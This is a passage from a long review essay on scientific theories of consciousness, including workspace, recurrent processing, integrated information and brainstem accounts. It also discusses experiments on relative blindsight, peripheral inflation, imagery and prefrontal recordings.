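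The evidence for workspace theory concerns which information people can use and report. Experiments on access cannot establish the further claim that experience is nothing more than broadcasting, but it does not follow that there is something more. Dennett called the influence of broadcast information "fame in the brain" and thought that once a scientist has explained all its effects, there is nothing left to explain. An illusionist can adopt workspace theory on those terms without changing any of the neuroscience. A realist who identifies experience with broadcasting has the harder job of explaining why this brain function, rather than any other, should be felt.

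### Feedback in the sensory areas

Lamme's recurrent processing theory places experience earlier. For roughly the first 100 milliseconds after an apple appears, signals sweep forward through the visual system, which extracts features such as colour and orientation. The sweep may go on to frontal areas that prepare actions. Meanwhile higher visual areas begin sending signals back to lower ones, and the exchange lets the brain group features into an object and separate it from its background. Only when this exchange widens to include frontal areas can the person attend to the apple, remember it and report it. Lamme separates how far the signals travel from whether they flow back:

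| How far signals travel | Forward only | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Within visual areas | Unconscious detection of features | Experience without access |
| As far as frontal areas | Unconscious preparation or control of action | Experience with access |

Lamme argues that feedback explains what is distinctive about seeing. A brain region that responds to faces does so even when the experimenter has made the face invisible. In a study he cites, people saw the face only when this region interacted with lower visual areas. This makes sense if seeing a face means combining its category with its shape, colour and other properties. Lamme doubts that frontal theories can explain this unity, or why an illusion persists after a person learns that it is an illusion.

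Of the theories in this section, Lamme's recurrent processing theory explains the least about the subject who has the experience. It implies that feedback in someone's visual cortex could amount to an experience of an apple even if she would sincerely deny having seen one. Lamme accepts this and holds that people who miss the gorilla did consciously see it. He compares the claim to the counterintuitive results of quantum physics. Fleming objected in the debate that a counterintuitive claim about consciousness may no longer be about consciousness. Reports of not seeing something can be wrong, but physicists could check quantum theory with instruments that did not depend on anyone's intuitions, and nobody has a comparable instrument for experience.

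Feedback is also too common to explain experience by itself. Lamme admits that it occurs in the spinal cord and probably persists in deeply unconscious people, and he calls the question of what else is necessary the "missing ingredient problem". He used to require feedback all the way to primary visual cortex but has dropped that condition. Dehaene adds that if each sense has its own loops, a person might have several separate experiences at once. He also says that no sensory loop explains the sudden awareness of having made a mistake.

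### Existing for itself

The psychiatrist and neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory works in the opposite direction, from experience to the brain. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start from the claim that experience exists and list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has. For example, when a woman wakes and sees a white wall, her bed and her body, her experience exists for her. It is also specific (the wall is white), unified (she does not see the left half separately from the right), definite (it includes the room in front of her but not what is behind her head) and structured (the body is on the bed). Albantakis and colleagues then look for physical counterparts of these properties. They count something as physically existing if it can be affected and have effects. Because an experience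 exists for itself, they reason, whatever underlies it must have causal power over itself.

The measure of this power, φ, is easiest to see in a system of two units that are each on or off. Suppose that each copies the other's last state. If both are on now, both will certainly be on next, whereas averaged over all four possible starting states that outcome has a probability of ¼. The theory multiplies the probability of the outcome by how far it exceeds chance, in bits:

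1 × log₂(1 / ¼) = 2

If the connections between the units are now cut, so that each receives only noise, the probability falls back to ¼ and all 2 bits disappear. Two units that each copied only themselves would also score 2 bits, but cutting the connections between them would change nothing, so there would be no reason to count them as one system. To find φ, theorists look for the cut that makes the least difference, allowing for how many connections it could sever, and measure how much information it destroys. They repeat the calculation for the system's causes and keep the smaller result, which is positive for the first pair and zero for the second.

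When systems overlap, integrated information theory counts only the one with the highest φ as a subject of experience. In one three-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues analyse, φ is 0.17 for one pair of units, 0.13 for all three and 0.06 for one member of the pair alone. The theory therefore counts only the pair as a subject and treats the third unit as part of the pair's surroundings.

The amount of experience depends on a second quantity, capital Φ, which adds up the φ values of the causal links within the winning system and of the overlaps among those links. Six units that copy one another in a ring form a single system with a Φ of only 7.65, because the ring has few overlapping links. Six units in a densely connected lattice can reach 6,747. Albantakis and colleagues think that much of the back of the cortex resembles such a lattice, and they place human experience mainly there.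 The cerebellum has several times as many neurons as the cortex, but it consists of modules that hardly interact, which would explain why it contributes nothing to experience. Inactive neurons also shape the experience, because Φ depends on what neurons could do to one another.

The theory thus treats something like Zahavi and Kriegel's for-me-ness as essential to experience and most other aspects of subjectivity as optional. Albantakis and colleagues say that an experience need not include a sense of self, a division between subject and object, or a location, and that people can lose each of these in dreams, in meditation or on drugs. The theory posits no subject beyond the physical system that has this power over itself.

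### Does integrated information theory assume what it should explain?

A critic can fairly complain that integrated information theory assumes subjectivity from the start, since its first axiom is that experience exists and its next is that experience exists *for itself*. Proponents reply that a theory of consciousness should start there. Melanie Boly, who presented the theory in the debate, said that it does not try to "squeeze" consciousness out of grey matter. Albantakis and colleagues argue that nobody can coherently doubt that experience exists, because doubting is itself an experience.

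Most realists will accept that reply, within its limits. Illusionists will not, because they think doubting is a cognitive process that a psychologist could describe without mentioning anything felt. They think the argument shows that something is happening in the doubter, but not that it has the special properties it seems to have.

I find the next step weaker than the first, and a realist can object to it too.

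"For itself" describes how an experience is present to someone, while "has causal power over itself" describes units that affect one another. Two units that copy each other have the second property but do not obviously have the first. Albantakis and colleagues call the step between the two an inference to a good explanation and do not claim to deduce one from the other. They then propose that an experience is identical to the causal structure of the system. The theory therefore proposes which physical property subjectivity is, much as workspace theorists do with broadcasting, rather than deriving subjectivity from something else.

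That strategy is respectable if the proposal leads to predictions that could fail. Boly said the theory would be in serious trouble if an approximation of Φ were higher during a generalised seizure, when people lose consciousness, or if the experience of space did not depend on grid-like networks in the cortex. However, Φ cannot be calculated exactly for a whole brain, and successful predictions would support a link between Φ and experience more than the claim that they are identical. The identity also has odd consequences. A self-driving car's computer could recognise everything on the road without consciously seeing any of it, while a large, simple grid could be highly conscious, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out. The "unfolding argument" against the theory is based on this separation of experience from behaviour, which also contributes to the charge that the theory is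 pseudoscience.

### Feeling and the brainstem

Dehaene cites the brainstem as an example of where information stays unconscious, because neurons there lack the necessary connection to the workspace. Other neuroscientists think experience begins there. Cottier (2026), in *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*, asks whether the structures beneath the cortex only power it or can sustain basic consciousness by themselves.

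These proposals share the idea that an animal has to keep its body going and cannot meet all its needs at once. Panksepp traced basic emotions to circuits below the cortex. Bjorn Merker argued in 2007 that the upper brainstem brings together what an animal needs, what is around it and what it could do next in a space centred on its body, which would give it a simple point of view. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms argues that feelings rank the needs, since hunger feels different from fear and whichever is more pressing takes over. He also argues that consciousness researchers were wrong to start with vision, because vision can happen unconsciously, whereas an unfelt feeling is a contradiction.

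The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio connects bodily regulation most directly with ownership of experience. In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he explains that signals from the heart, lungs and gut reach the brainstem through the vagus nerve and the spinal cord, and that the brain uses them to map the state of the whole organism. He thinks consciousness comes from the resulting feelings. He says mental activity may continue after brainstem damage, but it no longer belongs to anyone. On this account, a person's sight of an apple is their own because it comes with a continuous sense of how their one body is doing. Seth also starts from bodily regulation, but he treats feelings as predictions and does not make the brainstem their source.

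Marshall Devor and Mark Baron published the newest version of the brainstem theory in 2026, after an adversarial collaboration had failed to confirm key predictions of workspace and integrated information theory. Their main evidence is pain. Starr (2026), in *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness*, explains that electrical stimulation of the cortex can make people see flashes or hear sounds but rarely causes pain, and that pain has no cortical area of its own. Devor and Baron infer that the cortex processes information about pain while the feeling arises lower in the brain. *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience*, a 2025 review, points out that recognising an object takes elaborate processing, whereas the message of pain, to fight or flee, is available at the first synapse in the central nervous system. Raw consciousness could therefore have begun with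 pain, long before the cortex added detail.

Devor's laboratory also found that injecting tiny amounts of anaesthetic into one region of a rat's brainstem produces a state like general anaesthesia. *From molecule to oblivion* builds on such work to argue that some common anaesthetics abolish consciousness by acting on a small group of neurons in the brainstem, not by suppressing the whole brain.

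None of this rules out the power-supply view. On that view, we would also expect a small region to be able to switch off consciousness. The argument from pain is more interesting, but pain might depend on a pattern of activity across many cortical areas that an electrode in one place cannot reproduce. Cortical theorists have more trouble explaining children born without most of their cortex, some of whom seem to show pleasure and distress, though we cannot be sure from their behaviour what they feel.

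According to Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, Devor and Baron use "phenomenal consciousness" for the feeling of existing as an observer, the "me inside" that remains when someone closes her eyes and covers her ears. They count particular sights and sounds as access consciousness. Block, by contrast, treats the look of a red apple as a central case of phenomenal consciousness. Even if the brainstem produces the "me inside", that would not explain why red looks the way it does, and the explanation may well involve the cortex.

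The answer matters a great deal in practice. *When does consciousness arise?* (2026) argues from the early development of these structures that a primitive form of feeling may emerge in the third trimester of pregnancy. LeDoux would distinguish the activity of these circuits from feeling, as he distinguishes threat responses from fear. Solms's point about unfelt feelings does not answer him, because LeDoux denies that the circuits' activity is a feeling at all.

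### Disagreements about what needs explaining

The theories disagree about whether people who miss the gorilla experienced it. Lamme thinks they did. Boly thinks they may have experienced some of its simpler features without experiencing it as a gorilla. Dehaene and Fleming think they did not experience it at all, Dehaene because it never entered the workspace and Fleming because no higher-order representation accompanied it. In predictive theories, it depends on whether the gorilla was part of the brain's best guess about the world. Mudrik and colleagues report that the participants in the debate could not agree on a criterion for a conscious state, or on how to justify one.

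Dehaene and Fleming agree about the gorilla but want to explain different things. Fleming wants to know why experience can differ when performance is the same, and he allows that information might be broadcast widely and guide action while remaining unconscious. In his model, a clearly visible stimulus causes larger prediction errors throughout the system, which would look like ignition in a brain recording even if broadcasting had nothing to do with experience. Predictive theorists have also simulated a similar late signal that comes from preparing a report and shrinks or disappears when no report is needed. Finding ignition is therefore not enough to favour workspace theory.

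Lamme and Dehaene disagree about unity. Lamme thinks a theory of consciousness must explain how the brain combines features into objects, while Dehaene thinks it need only explain what makes the result conscious, and leaves the combining to vision science. Predictive theorists are closer to Lamme, because they try to explain why experiences have the character they do, including emotions and the experience of being a self.

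Researchers have not always tested the theories on what they are supposed to explain. Mudrik and colleagues cite a database of 503 experiments in which 97 percent of those on recurrent processing theory concern the contents of consciousness, while 81 percent of those on integrated information theory concern whether someone is conscious at all. A theory's success on one question is little evidence that it can answer the other, and neither question is directly about why an experience seems to belong to someone.

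## Behavioural experiments on seeing, confidence and imagination

Fleming wants to explain why experience can differ when performance is the same, which assumes that it does differ. To test this assumption, experimenters look for two conditions in which people answer questions about a stimulus equally well, then check whether what they report seeing still differs. If it does, a difference in performance cannot be the reason.

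Higher-order theorists expect such cases, because in their theories one representation guides the answers and another makes the person aware of the first. First-order theorists have to look for a difference in the first-order representation that the questions did not measure. Blindsight is the best-known example, but patients are rare, so most experimenters look for milder effects in healthy people.

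### Equal accuracy, unequal awareness

In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (2006), Lau and Passingham flashed a square or a diamond, followed by a mask, a larger figure that fitted around the target's outline. As the delay before such a mask grows, accuracy falls and then recovers, so a short and a longer delay can produce the same accuracy. Participants said which shape had appeared, then whether they had seen it or guessed. According to extracts in MindBlog's *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (2006), accuracy was very similar at delays of 33 and 100 milliseconds, but participants were more likely to say they had guessed when the delay was 33 milliseconds. Lau and Passingham called this "relative blindsight" because awareness was reduced but not absent.

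Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, repeated the experiment with 30 students and found the same pattern at 35 and 105 milliseconds. But they doubt that the students used the same information at both delays. At the short delay, target and mask fuse into a single image containing four small black triangles. A student could work out the shape from the triangles without seeing it, whereas at the long delay the shape was visible. In a second experiment, 22 other students said whether a dot was missing from the left or right column of a target, a task in which fusion gives no extra clue. Accuracy matched between delays of 28 and 250 milliseconds, and between 56 and 112. This time, reported awareness matched too.

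The triangles are a plausible explanation for the original effect, but the second experiment cannot show that they caused it, because it also used a completely different target. Maniscalco and Lau (2016), in *The signal processing architecture underlying subjective reports of sensory awareness*, replicated the effect. Peters, Ro and Lau (2016), in *Who's afraid of response bias?*, say that the stimuli in this replication were better matched for information.

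Another objection concerns how readily people say "seen". Jannati and Di Lollo told 11 students to press a button if they *thought* they saw the target, rather than if they *actually* saw it. Reports of seeing rose markedly, but accuracy stayed the same. Balsdon and Azzopardi had participants rate their confidence from 1 to 4. They found relative blindsight when they counted ratings of 3 and 4 as "seen", but not when they counted all ratings above 1.

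Peters and colleagues reply with an analogy. Suppose more people in the United States than in Hong Kong weigh over 200 pounds. If a researcher defined "overweight" as anything over 50 pounds, nearly everyone in both places would qualify and the difference would vanish, but the populations would still differ in weight. This is a good answer to the claim that an effect must be unreal if it depends on the criterion. The analogy is less helpful because a researcher can weigh people without deciding who is overweight, but has no comparable way to measure experience. Peters and colleagues also call the effect small, though replicable, and say that Lau's laboratory has moved on to better methods.

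In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, Peters and Lau (2015) tested whether healthy people can perceive something with no awareness at all. They didn't rely on reports of being unaware, since people may give such reports despite having a faint experience. According to *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness*, each trial had two intervals filled with masks, and a striped patch appeared in only one of them. Participants judged the tilt of the stripes in both intervals and bet on their judgments. Someone who perceived the tilt without awareness would judge it better than chance, but her bets would not favour the interval that contained the patch. Peters and Lau found no sign of this, because people's bets became informative at about the same visibility as their judgments. So if relative blindsight is real in healthy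 people, it is probably a difference between more and less awareness.

### Inflation at the edge of vision

Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze. People cannot identify a playing card at the edge of their vision, yet the whole scene seems detailed to them. In *Defending subjective inflation*, Knotts, Michel and Odegaard (2020) attribute part of this impression to subjective inflation, which occurs when people rate what they see more highly in one condition than in another despite performing equally well in both. On their account, the signal from the edge of vision is coarse, but the brain overestimates it, so it does not feel coarse.

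Abid (2019), in *Deflating inflation*, describes two of the main experiments. In one, Solovey and colleagues asked people to detect a stimulus at the centre or the edge of vision, and raised the contrast at the edge until people were equally sensitive in both places. Participants still said "yes" more often at the edge, whether or not anything was there, and kept doing so when told after every trial whether they had been right. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

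| Where the stimulus might appear | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Edge | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.50 |

Her sensitivity is the same in both places, and her accuracy is nearly the same (69 and 67 percent) if a stimulus appears on half the trials. But her criterion is more liberal at the edge, where she reports a stimulus on half of the trials that have none.

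In the other experiment, Odegaard and colleagues measured confidence. Participants judged the tilt of a striped patch that appeared either alone or between two others. The neighbouring patches make the middle one harder to make out, an effect called crowding that is common at the edge of vision. Crowding barely changed participants' confidence when they were right but raised it when they were wrong. Their confidence was therefore a less reliable guide to whether they were right.

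Inflation would fit a higher-order theory, since the sensory signal could be poor while the brain's assessment of it made experience seem rich. But it would not prove that experience is sparse. *An embarrassment of richnesses* argues that someone who wrongly reports stripes at the edge may have an illusory experience of stripes there. Her experience would then differ from the scene but be no less rich. First-order and higher-order theorists have since examined inflation in a joint study.

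### Has experience changed, or only the answer?

Abid argues that we can't infer anything about experience from a liberal criterion unless we already know why it is liberal. Even if the criterion resists feedback, its cause may not be perceptual. A superstitious friend of his keeps knocking on wood no matter how much evidence he hears against it, and nobody would call that habit perceptual. Abid thinks confidence is no better a guide to experience, because a student absorbed in Descartes may lose confidence in everything she sees without her vision getting any worse.

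The arithmetic supports him. Suppose the internal evidence averages 0 without a stimulus and 1 with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and the person says "yes" when it exceeds 0.5. This gives the figures for the centre. We can get the figures for the edge either by lowering the threshold to 0 or by keeping it at 0.5 and adding 0.5 to the evidence on every trial, as if the person always seemed to see a little more than was there. Both changes produce 84 percent hits and 50 percent false alarms, so we cannot tell from these two numbers which change occurred.

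Knotts and colleagues accept that the data fit both interpretations but argue that the perceptual one explains them better. They doubt that anything like superstition affects whether people report faint stripes in a laboratory. They also point out that familiar illusions change the criterion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to people who know they are equal. In animals, experimenters have made the criterion more liberal or more conservative, without affecting sensitivity, by changing the excitability of the primary visual cortex.

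These examples show that a shift in criterion can be perceptual, but to show that a particular shift is, researchers need an independent reason to think that appearances have changed. Gao, Wang and Rahnev (2024) had such a reason in *Objectively quantifying subjective phenomena*, which studied an illusion in which faces flashed one after another at the edge of vision come to look grotesque. People spontaneously describe these faces as deformed, so a shift in criterion is a sensible measure of the illusion. In three experiments with 27 people each, participants saw either 15 flashes or a single one, which causes no illusion, and said whether one of the last two faces had really been distorted. They were more inclined to say yes after 15 flashes. Simple ratings of distortion were less trustworthy, since people who gave high ratings to normal faces after 15 flashes tended to do so after one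 flash too (a correlation of 0.61).

Abid also presents inflation theorists with a dilemma. If the shift is not perceptual, it has nothing to do with how things look, and if it is, inflation seems to be the same as filling-in, in which the visual system completes missing detail. Knotts and colleagues answer by comparing inflation to the sense that a square continues behind a disc that partly covers it. The hidden corner seems present, although nobody sees its colour or edges. Inflation might likewise make detail at the edge of vision seem present without supplying any. They admit that inflation and filling-in may always occur together.

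Experiments on confidence have since made general inflation less likely. Toscani, Mamassian and Valsecchi (2021), in *Underconfidence in peripheral vision*, had people judge the tilt of one striped patch at the centre of vision and another at the edge, and say which judgment was more likely to be right. People trusted the centre more even when they were equally accurate in both places. Sharvashidze, Toscani and Valsecchi (2025), in *Peripheral overconfidence in a scene categorization task*, found the opposite with a different task. Twelve people saw photographs for 50 milliseconds, with only the middle or only the surround visible, and classified each as a desert, beach, mountain or forest. They were too confident about what they saw at the edge. The surround's larger area may have contributed, but Sharvashidze and colleagues suggest that people trust each part of their vision for what it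 usually does well, which at the edge includes recognising a forest but not judging the tilt of a stripe.

*How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) reports preliminary findings from another group that are harder to reconcile with inflation. People again said "yes" more readily at the unattended edge, even after the experimenters had told them about this bias. But when performance was matched, their confidence fell towards the edge. Odegaard and colleagues had linked their findings to experience because overconfidence and liberal detection occurred together. If one can occur without the other, that argument is much weaker. Attention may explain some of the conflict, since Toscani and colleagues' participants attended to both patches, while most evidence for inflation comes from locations that receive little attention.

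Beatson and colleagues think that perception itself contributes to the richness. In the uniformity illusion, people stare at the centre of a display whose outer part differs, for example in colour, and after some seconds the whole display often seems to match the centre. In a 2026 experiment by Otten and colleagues, the centre then changed to match the outer part, so that the display really was uniform. Many people still saw the outer part as it had appeared during the illusion, and the illusion biased their settings when they had to reproduce that part's colour or the size of its elements. A generous standard for saying "yes" does not easily explain these results.

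### Imagining a pattern and seeing it

Experiments on imagination shift the criterion in a way that gives some idea of why it shifts. Dijkstra and Fleming had found that people looking for a faint pattern report it more often if they are also imagining it. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, asked whether people notice this. The 102 participants in their first experiment looked for tilted stripes in flickering noise. The stripes were there on half the trials and grew clearer over two seconds, roughly as a mental image does. Depending on the block, participants imagined the same stripes, stripes at right angles to them, or nothing. After each trial they said whether stripes had appeared and how sure they were.

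Compared with imagining nothing, imagining the same stripes made the criterion more liberal and left sensitivity unchanged. Imagining the other stripes reduced sensitivity but had no clear effect on the criterion. This suggests that participants did not say "yes" more often merely because they were imagining something, though the direct comparison between the two kinds of imagery was not quite statistically significant.

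Confidence could show whether participants knew that imagery was affecting their answers. A participant who realises that her imagination is making her see stripes might still answer "yes", but she should be less confident than usual. Dijkstra and colleagues estimated how much evidence participants needed before they gave a confident answer, and found that this threshold had shifted along with the threshold for saying "yes". Participants seemed unaware of the error while they were making it, and a second experiment with 111 people gave the same result. At the end of the experiment, participants did show some awareness that imagery had affected their answers in general, but the degree of awareness was unrelated to their trial-by-trial confidence.

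Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that the error is perceptual because a mental image adds to the evidence for stripes, and the brain treats the total as a signal from outside. This is the second of the two changes in the worked example, and there is a reason to prefer it here, since forming an image of something plausibly adds to the evidence for it. The confidence data rule out a deliberate policy of saying "yes", but they are weaker evidence against an unnoticed bias in judgment, which could move both thresholds together.

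Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, ask why a brain is open to this mistake. Someone who wants to know whether a couch will fit through a door can imagine turning it. To get the right answer, she has to use what her perceptual system has learned about how objects look as they move. The brain could keep a second copy of that system for imagining, which would prevent any confusion but waste a great deal of tissue. It could copy only the image of the couch, but she could not turn that image, just as no one can play on from a photograph of a video game's screen. The efficient solution is to imagine with the perceptual system itself, and recordings suggest that human brains do this. The brain then needs a way to tell whether the couch is imagined or seen.

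No single sign is enough to distinguish imagination from perception. Mental images are usually less detailed than perceptions, but some tasks require detailed images, such as imagining an unfamiliar dish to decide whether one would like it. People usually produce images deliberately, but some images arise involuntarily, and people also deliberately pay attention to real objects. Dijkstra and colleagues infer that the brain combines several such signs and weights them according to the task.

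This strengthens one part of Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory, since it gives a reason why a brain would need such a mechanism. It does not show that the mechanism's classifications make anything conscious. A person who pictures an apple and knows that she is picturing it still has an experience of an apple, if a faint one, so the distinction between real and imagined separates two kinds of experience. In Lau's theory, a signal produces no experience when the mechanism classifies it as noise, and the imagery experiments do not test that classification. A lucid dreamer knows that she is dreaming while the dream continues to feel real, so there may be at least two kinds of monitoring, one that affects how things seem and another that affects what a person believes about them.

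### Confidence in a brief memory

Lamme argues from memory experiments that people experience more of a brief display than they can report. Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025) tested a consequence of this view in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*. If people are as conscious of iconic memory, the short-lived visual trace, as they are of what they hold in mind for longer, they should know equally well in both cases when they are remembering correctly. The study was a registered report, so the journal reviewed its hypotheses and methods before the data were collected.

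The 101 participants saw a ring of coloured letters for 250 milliseconds. They learned which letter to locate either 250 milliseconds or eight seconds after the ring vanished, then clicked on its position and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The next ring with the same delay had one more letter after a correct answer and one fewer after an error, which kept accuracy near 50 percent at both delays. Comay and colleagues measured metacognition as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen error, counting ties as half.

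People could cope with more letters at the short delay, as in earlier work on iconic memory. But their confidence tracked their accuracy better at the long delay, a moderate effect of about half a standard deviation. Confidence was slightly lower at the short delay. Comay and colleagues had also expected it to be inflated there, because noisy signals reach extreme values more often than clear ones, and people who don't allow for the noise will mistake an extreme value for strong evidence. An unplanned analysis found some sign of higher confidence on errors alone, but this disappeared in a model that fitted the data better.

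These results count against the view that iconic memory is as open to introspection as working memory. Metacognition may have been better at the eight-second delay only because people had longer to think about how sure they were. An earlier experiment by Vandenbroucke and colleagues partly answers this worry, because it found the same disadvantage for iconic memory in a task where the length of the delay could not explain it. It is less clear whether the results count against rich experience. Metacognition at the short delay was better than chance, so people had some access to the trace. Someone who cannot say where the letter K was may still have experienced a ring of letter-like shapes, which the task gave her no way to report. Block could add that people might experience more than they can judge through metacognition, just as he thinks they experience more than they can access.

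### Attention to something unseen

In 2016, Webb, Kean and Graziano tested attention schema theory's prediction that people control their attention poorly when they are unaware of what they are attending to. They used masking to vary whether people were aware of a visual cue, and measured how strongly the cue drew attention by its effect on responses to a later target. The cue drew people's attention even when they were unaware of it, but they controlled that attention less well than when they were aware of it.

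The theory predicts this result, which also supports the broader claim that attention and awareness are separable. But other theories can explain it too. In a workspace theory, for instance, people need conscious access to a cue before they can use it flexibly, so they should also control attention poorly without that access. A mask strong enough to hide a cue may also weaken the signal a person needs to control attention to it. To separate these explanations, experimenters would have to match the strength of the cue's signal and vary only awareness, which is much harder than matching accuracy on a question about squares and diamonds. Awareness was also judged from people's reports again, so some participants classed as unaware may have been faintly aware of the cue.

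People can also miss the same thing for different reasons. In *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, 30 participants looked for an illusory triangle in a rapid stream of images. Sometimes a mask hid the triangle, and sometimes it appeared so soon after an earlier target that participants were still occupied with that target. The experimenters adjusted the mask until performance was equal in the two cases, and metacognition was also equal. Behaviour alone did not distinguish a blocked signal from a lapse of attention, so the experimenters also recorded brain activity.

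### What a report is evidence of

Some of the uncertainty about reports comes from offering people only two answers, such as "seen" and "guessed". *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* cites studies in which apparent cases of unconscious perception, including some in blindsight, disappeared when people could choose among four grades from "no experience" to "clear experience". More grades let people report weak experiences, but each person still has to decide what counts as a weak experience rather than none.

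Knotts and colleagues propose trusting reports until there is specific evidence that something other than experience has influenced them. They argue that if critics may assume a complicated enough bias in judgment, they can make any report fit the claim that experience stayed the same. This is a reasonable rule for experiments, and most of psychology depends on it. However, it cannot decide between first-order and higher-order theories, because they differ on which processes belong to experience. Even if everyone agreed that some mechanism overrates signals from the edge of vision, Lau could say that the mechanism's output is part of what makes the edge look detailed. A first-order theorist could say that the mechanism acted after the edge's appearance was fixed and changed only the person's opinion of it. Both would predict the same answers and the same confidence.

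An illusionist has less trouble here. If seeming to see detail consists in representing it and being disposed to judge that it is there, then enough behavioural tests would eventually establish how things seem to someone. Such tests could check whether the impression resists correction and whether it carries over to reproducing a colour. The remaining question would be where in the brain the overestimate arises. Realists can use the same tests, and a realist who identifies experience with a brain process will also want that question answered. But if experience is something beyond what people are disposed to judge, it might differ between two people who gave the same results on every test, and no experiment on reports and confidence could detect the difference.

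## Brain recordings, brain damage and brain stimulation

Experiments on reports and confidence cannot always show whether a mechanism changes a person's experience or only their judgment about it. In those cases, neuroscientists can look for the mechanism in the brain and see what happens when it is missing. Most agree that seeing an apple normally requires activity in visual areas at the back of the brain. They disagree about whether activity elsewhere, especially in the prefrontal cortex, contributes to the experience or only helps the person report and use it.

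Michel, in *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex*, calls the two sides prefrontalists and localists. He is a prefrontalist, and he divides prefrontalist theories into two groups. In the first, which includes Dehaene's version of workspace theory and rich higher-order theories, prefrontal neurons form a second representation of what the person sees. Researchers should then be able to decode what the person sees from prefrontal activity. In the second, which includes Lau's theory, prefrontal mechanisms act on the representation in the visual system without copying it. Michel compares the prefrontal cortex in these theories to a light switch, which shows whether the light is on but not what it illuminates.

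Different results would therefore count against different theories:

| Theory | Recordings | Damage or stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Experience of an apple without any wider spread of information about it | Normal experience after the loss of the workspace's main hubs |
| Rich higher-order | Experience whose content appears only in sensory areas | Normal experience after the loss of the higher-order areas |
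| Sparse higher-order | No higher-order difference between seen and unseen when performance is equal | Normal experience without the monitoring mechanism |
| Recurrent processing | The same feedback in visual areas whether or not the person sees anything | Visual experience without feedback among visual areas |
| Integrated information | Experience that follows activity at the front of the brain and ignores the structure at the back | Normal visual experience after the loss of the grid-like areas at the back |
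| Brainstem | Changes in basic feeling with no change in the brainstem | No feeling at all in someone who has lost only the cortex |

Cleeremans allows redescription to happen anywhere in the brain, and neither attention schema theory nor predictive processing depends on the role of any single region. Much of the evidence about the prefrontal cortex is therefore only indirectly relevant to these theories.

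### Recordings when people report what they see

Michel reviews many experiments that compare trials in which participants see a stimulus with trials in which they don't. When Del Cul and colleagues varied the strength of a mask, early activity in visual areas rose with the strength of the stimulus, whether or not participants saw it. From about 300 milliseconds, prefrontal activity and later visual activity both varied with what participants reported.

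Lau and Passingham ran their relative blindsight experiment in a brain scanner. They found activity that differed along with reports of seeing only in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe. Schölvinck and Rees got another awkward result for localists when they studied motion-induced blindness, in which a bright spot on a moving background seems to vanish for a few seconds at a time. Activity representing the spot in early visual areas increased when the spot seemed to vanish but decreased when they actually removed it.

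Localists can accept most of this, because later visual activity also followed people's reports, and Lamme's theory is about that later activity, not the first response to a stimulus. Michel concedes that functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, can miss real differences in visual cortex because it isn't sensitive enough.

In *Cortical and subcortical signatures of conscious object recognition* (2021), Levinson, Podvalny and colleagues showed 25 people pictures of faces, animals, houses and manufactured objects, at a contrast where each person recognised about half. The pictures activated much the same frontal and sensory areas whether or not people recognised them, but more strongly when they did. Levinson and colleagues think this conflicts with workspace theory, which predicts that conscious perception recruits large networks that are otherwise mostly inactive.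 But they had told participants to answer "no" if they saw only lines or cloudy shapes. People may therefore have been conscious of something on many "unrecognised" trials, and a workspace theorist would then expect the frontal areas to respond.

### Designs without reports

A person who reports seeing an apple has also made a decision about it and prepared an answer. To separate the experience from these consequences, researchers record brain activity while people see things without having to report them. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to infer what people saw.

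One method uses inattentional blindness. Participants do a task at the centre of a screen and fail to notice shapes around it. The experimenter then tells them about the shapes and has them repeat the task, so they now see the shapes but still have no reason to report them. Another method relies on involuntary eye movements. If one eye gets stripes drifting left and the other gets stripes drifting right, the eyes follow whichever stripes the person currently sees. In the third method, the experimenter presents stimuli well above and well below the threshold for seeing and assumes that people see the strong ones. Because the stimuli differ physically, researchers have to compare the results with a condition that includes reports.

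Much of the supposed prefrontal signature of experience disappears in experiments with these designs. Workspace theorists once predicted that the P3b, a slow electrical wave that appears over the scalp 300 milliseconds or more after a stimulus, would accompany every conscious perception. Michel describes experiments by Pitts and colleagues in which the P3b disappeared when people consciously saw stimuli irrelevant to their task. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* (2026) describes another candidate, the visual awareness negativity, which arises earlier, at about 200 milliseconds, over posterior sensory regions and fits localist theories better.

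Frässle and colleagues also found reduced prefrontal activity in a study that compared binocular rivalry with a replay in which the pictures actually alternated. When participants pressed buttons to report each switch, rivalry activated prefrontal areas much more than the replay did, but most of this difference disappeared when participants only watched. Michel endorses an explanation by the neuroscientist Richard Passingham, who points out that people experience switches during the replay too. If prefrontal cortex is active in both conditions, subtracting one from the other will hide that activity.

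Some prefrontal activity still tracks what an animal sees when it gives no report. Kapoor and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys during rivalry and could decode which direction of motion the animals were seeing, which they inferred from eye movements instead of reports. Stockart and colleagues say that several animal studies show clear prefrontal contributions that fMRI and scalp recordings had not readily revealed, perhaps because the signals are brief or involve few neurons. However, such studies typically use only two monkeys, trained for a long time with rewards. Electrodes inside the human brain would help, but surgeons place them where they suspect epilepsy begins, so the electrodes sample some regions poorly.

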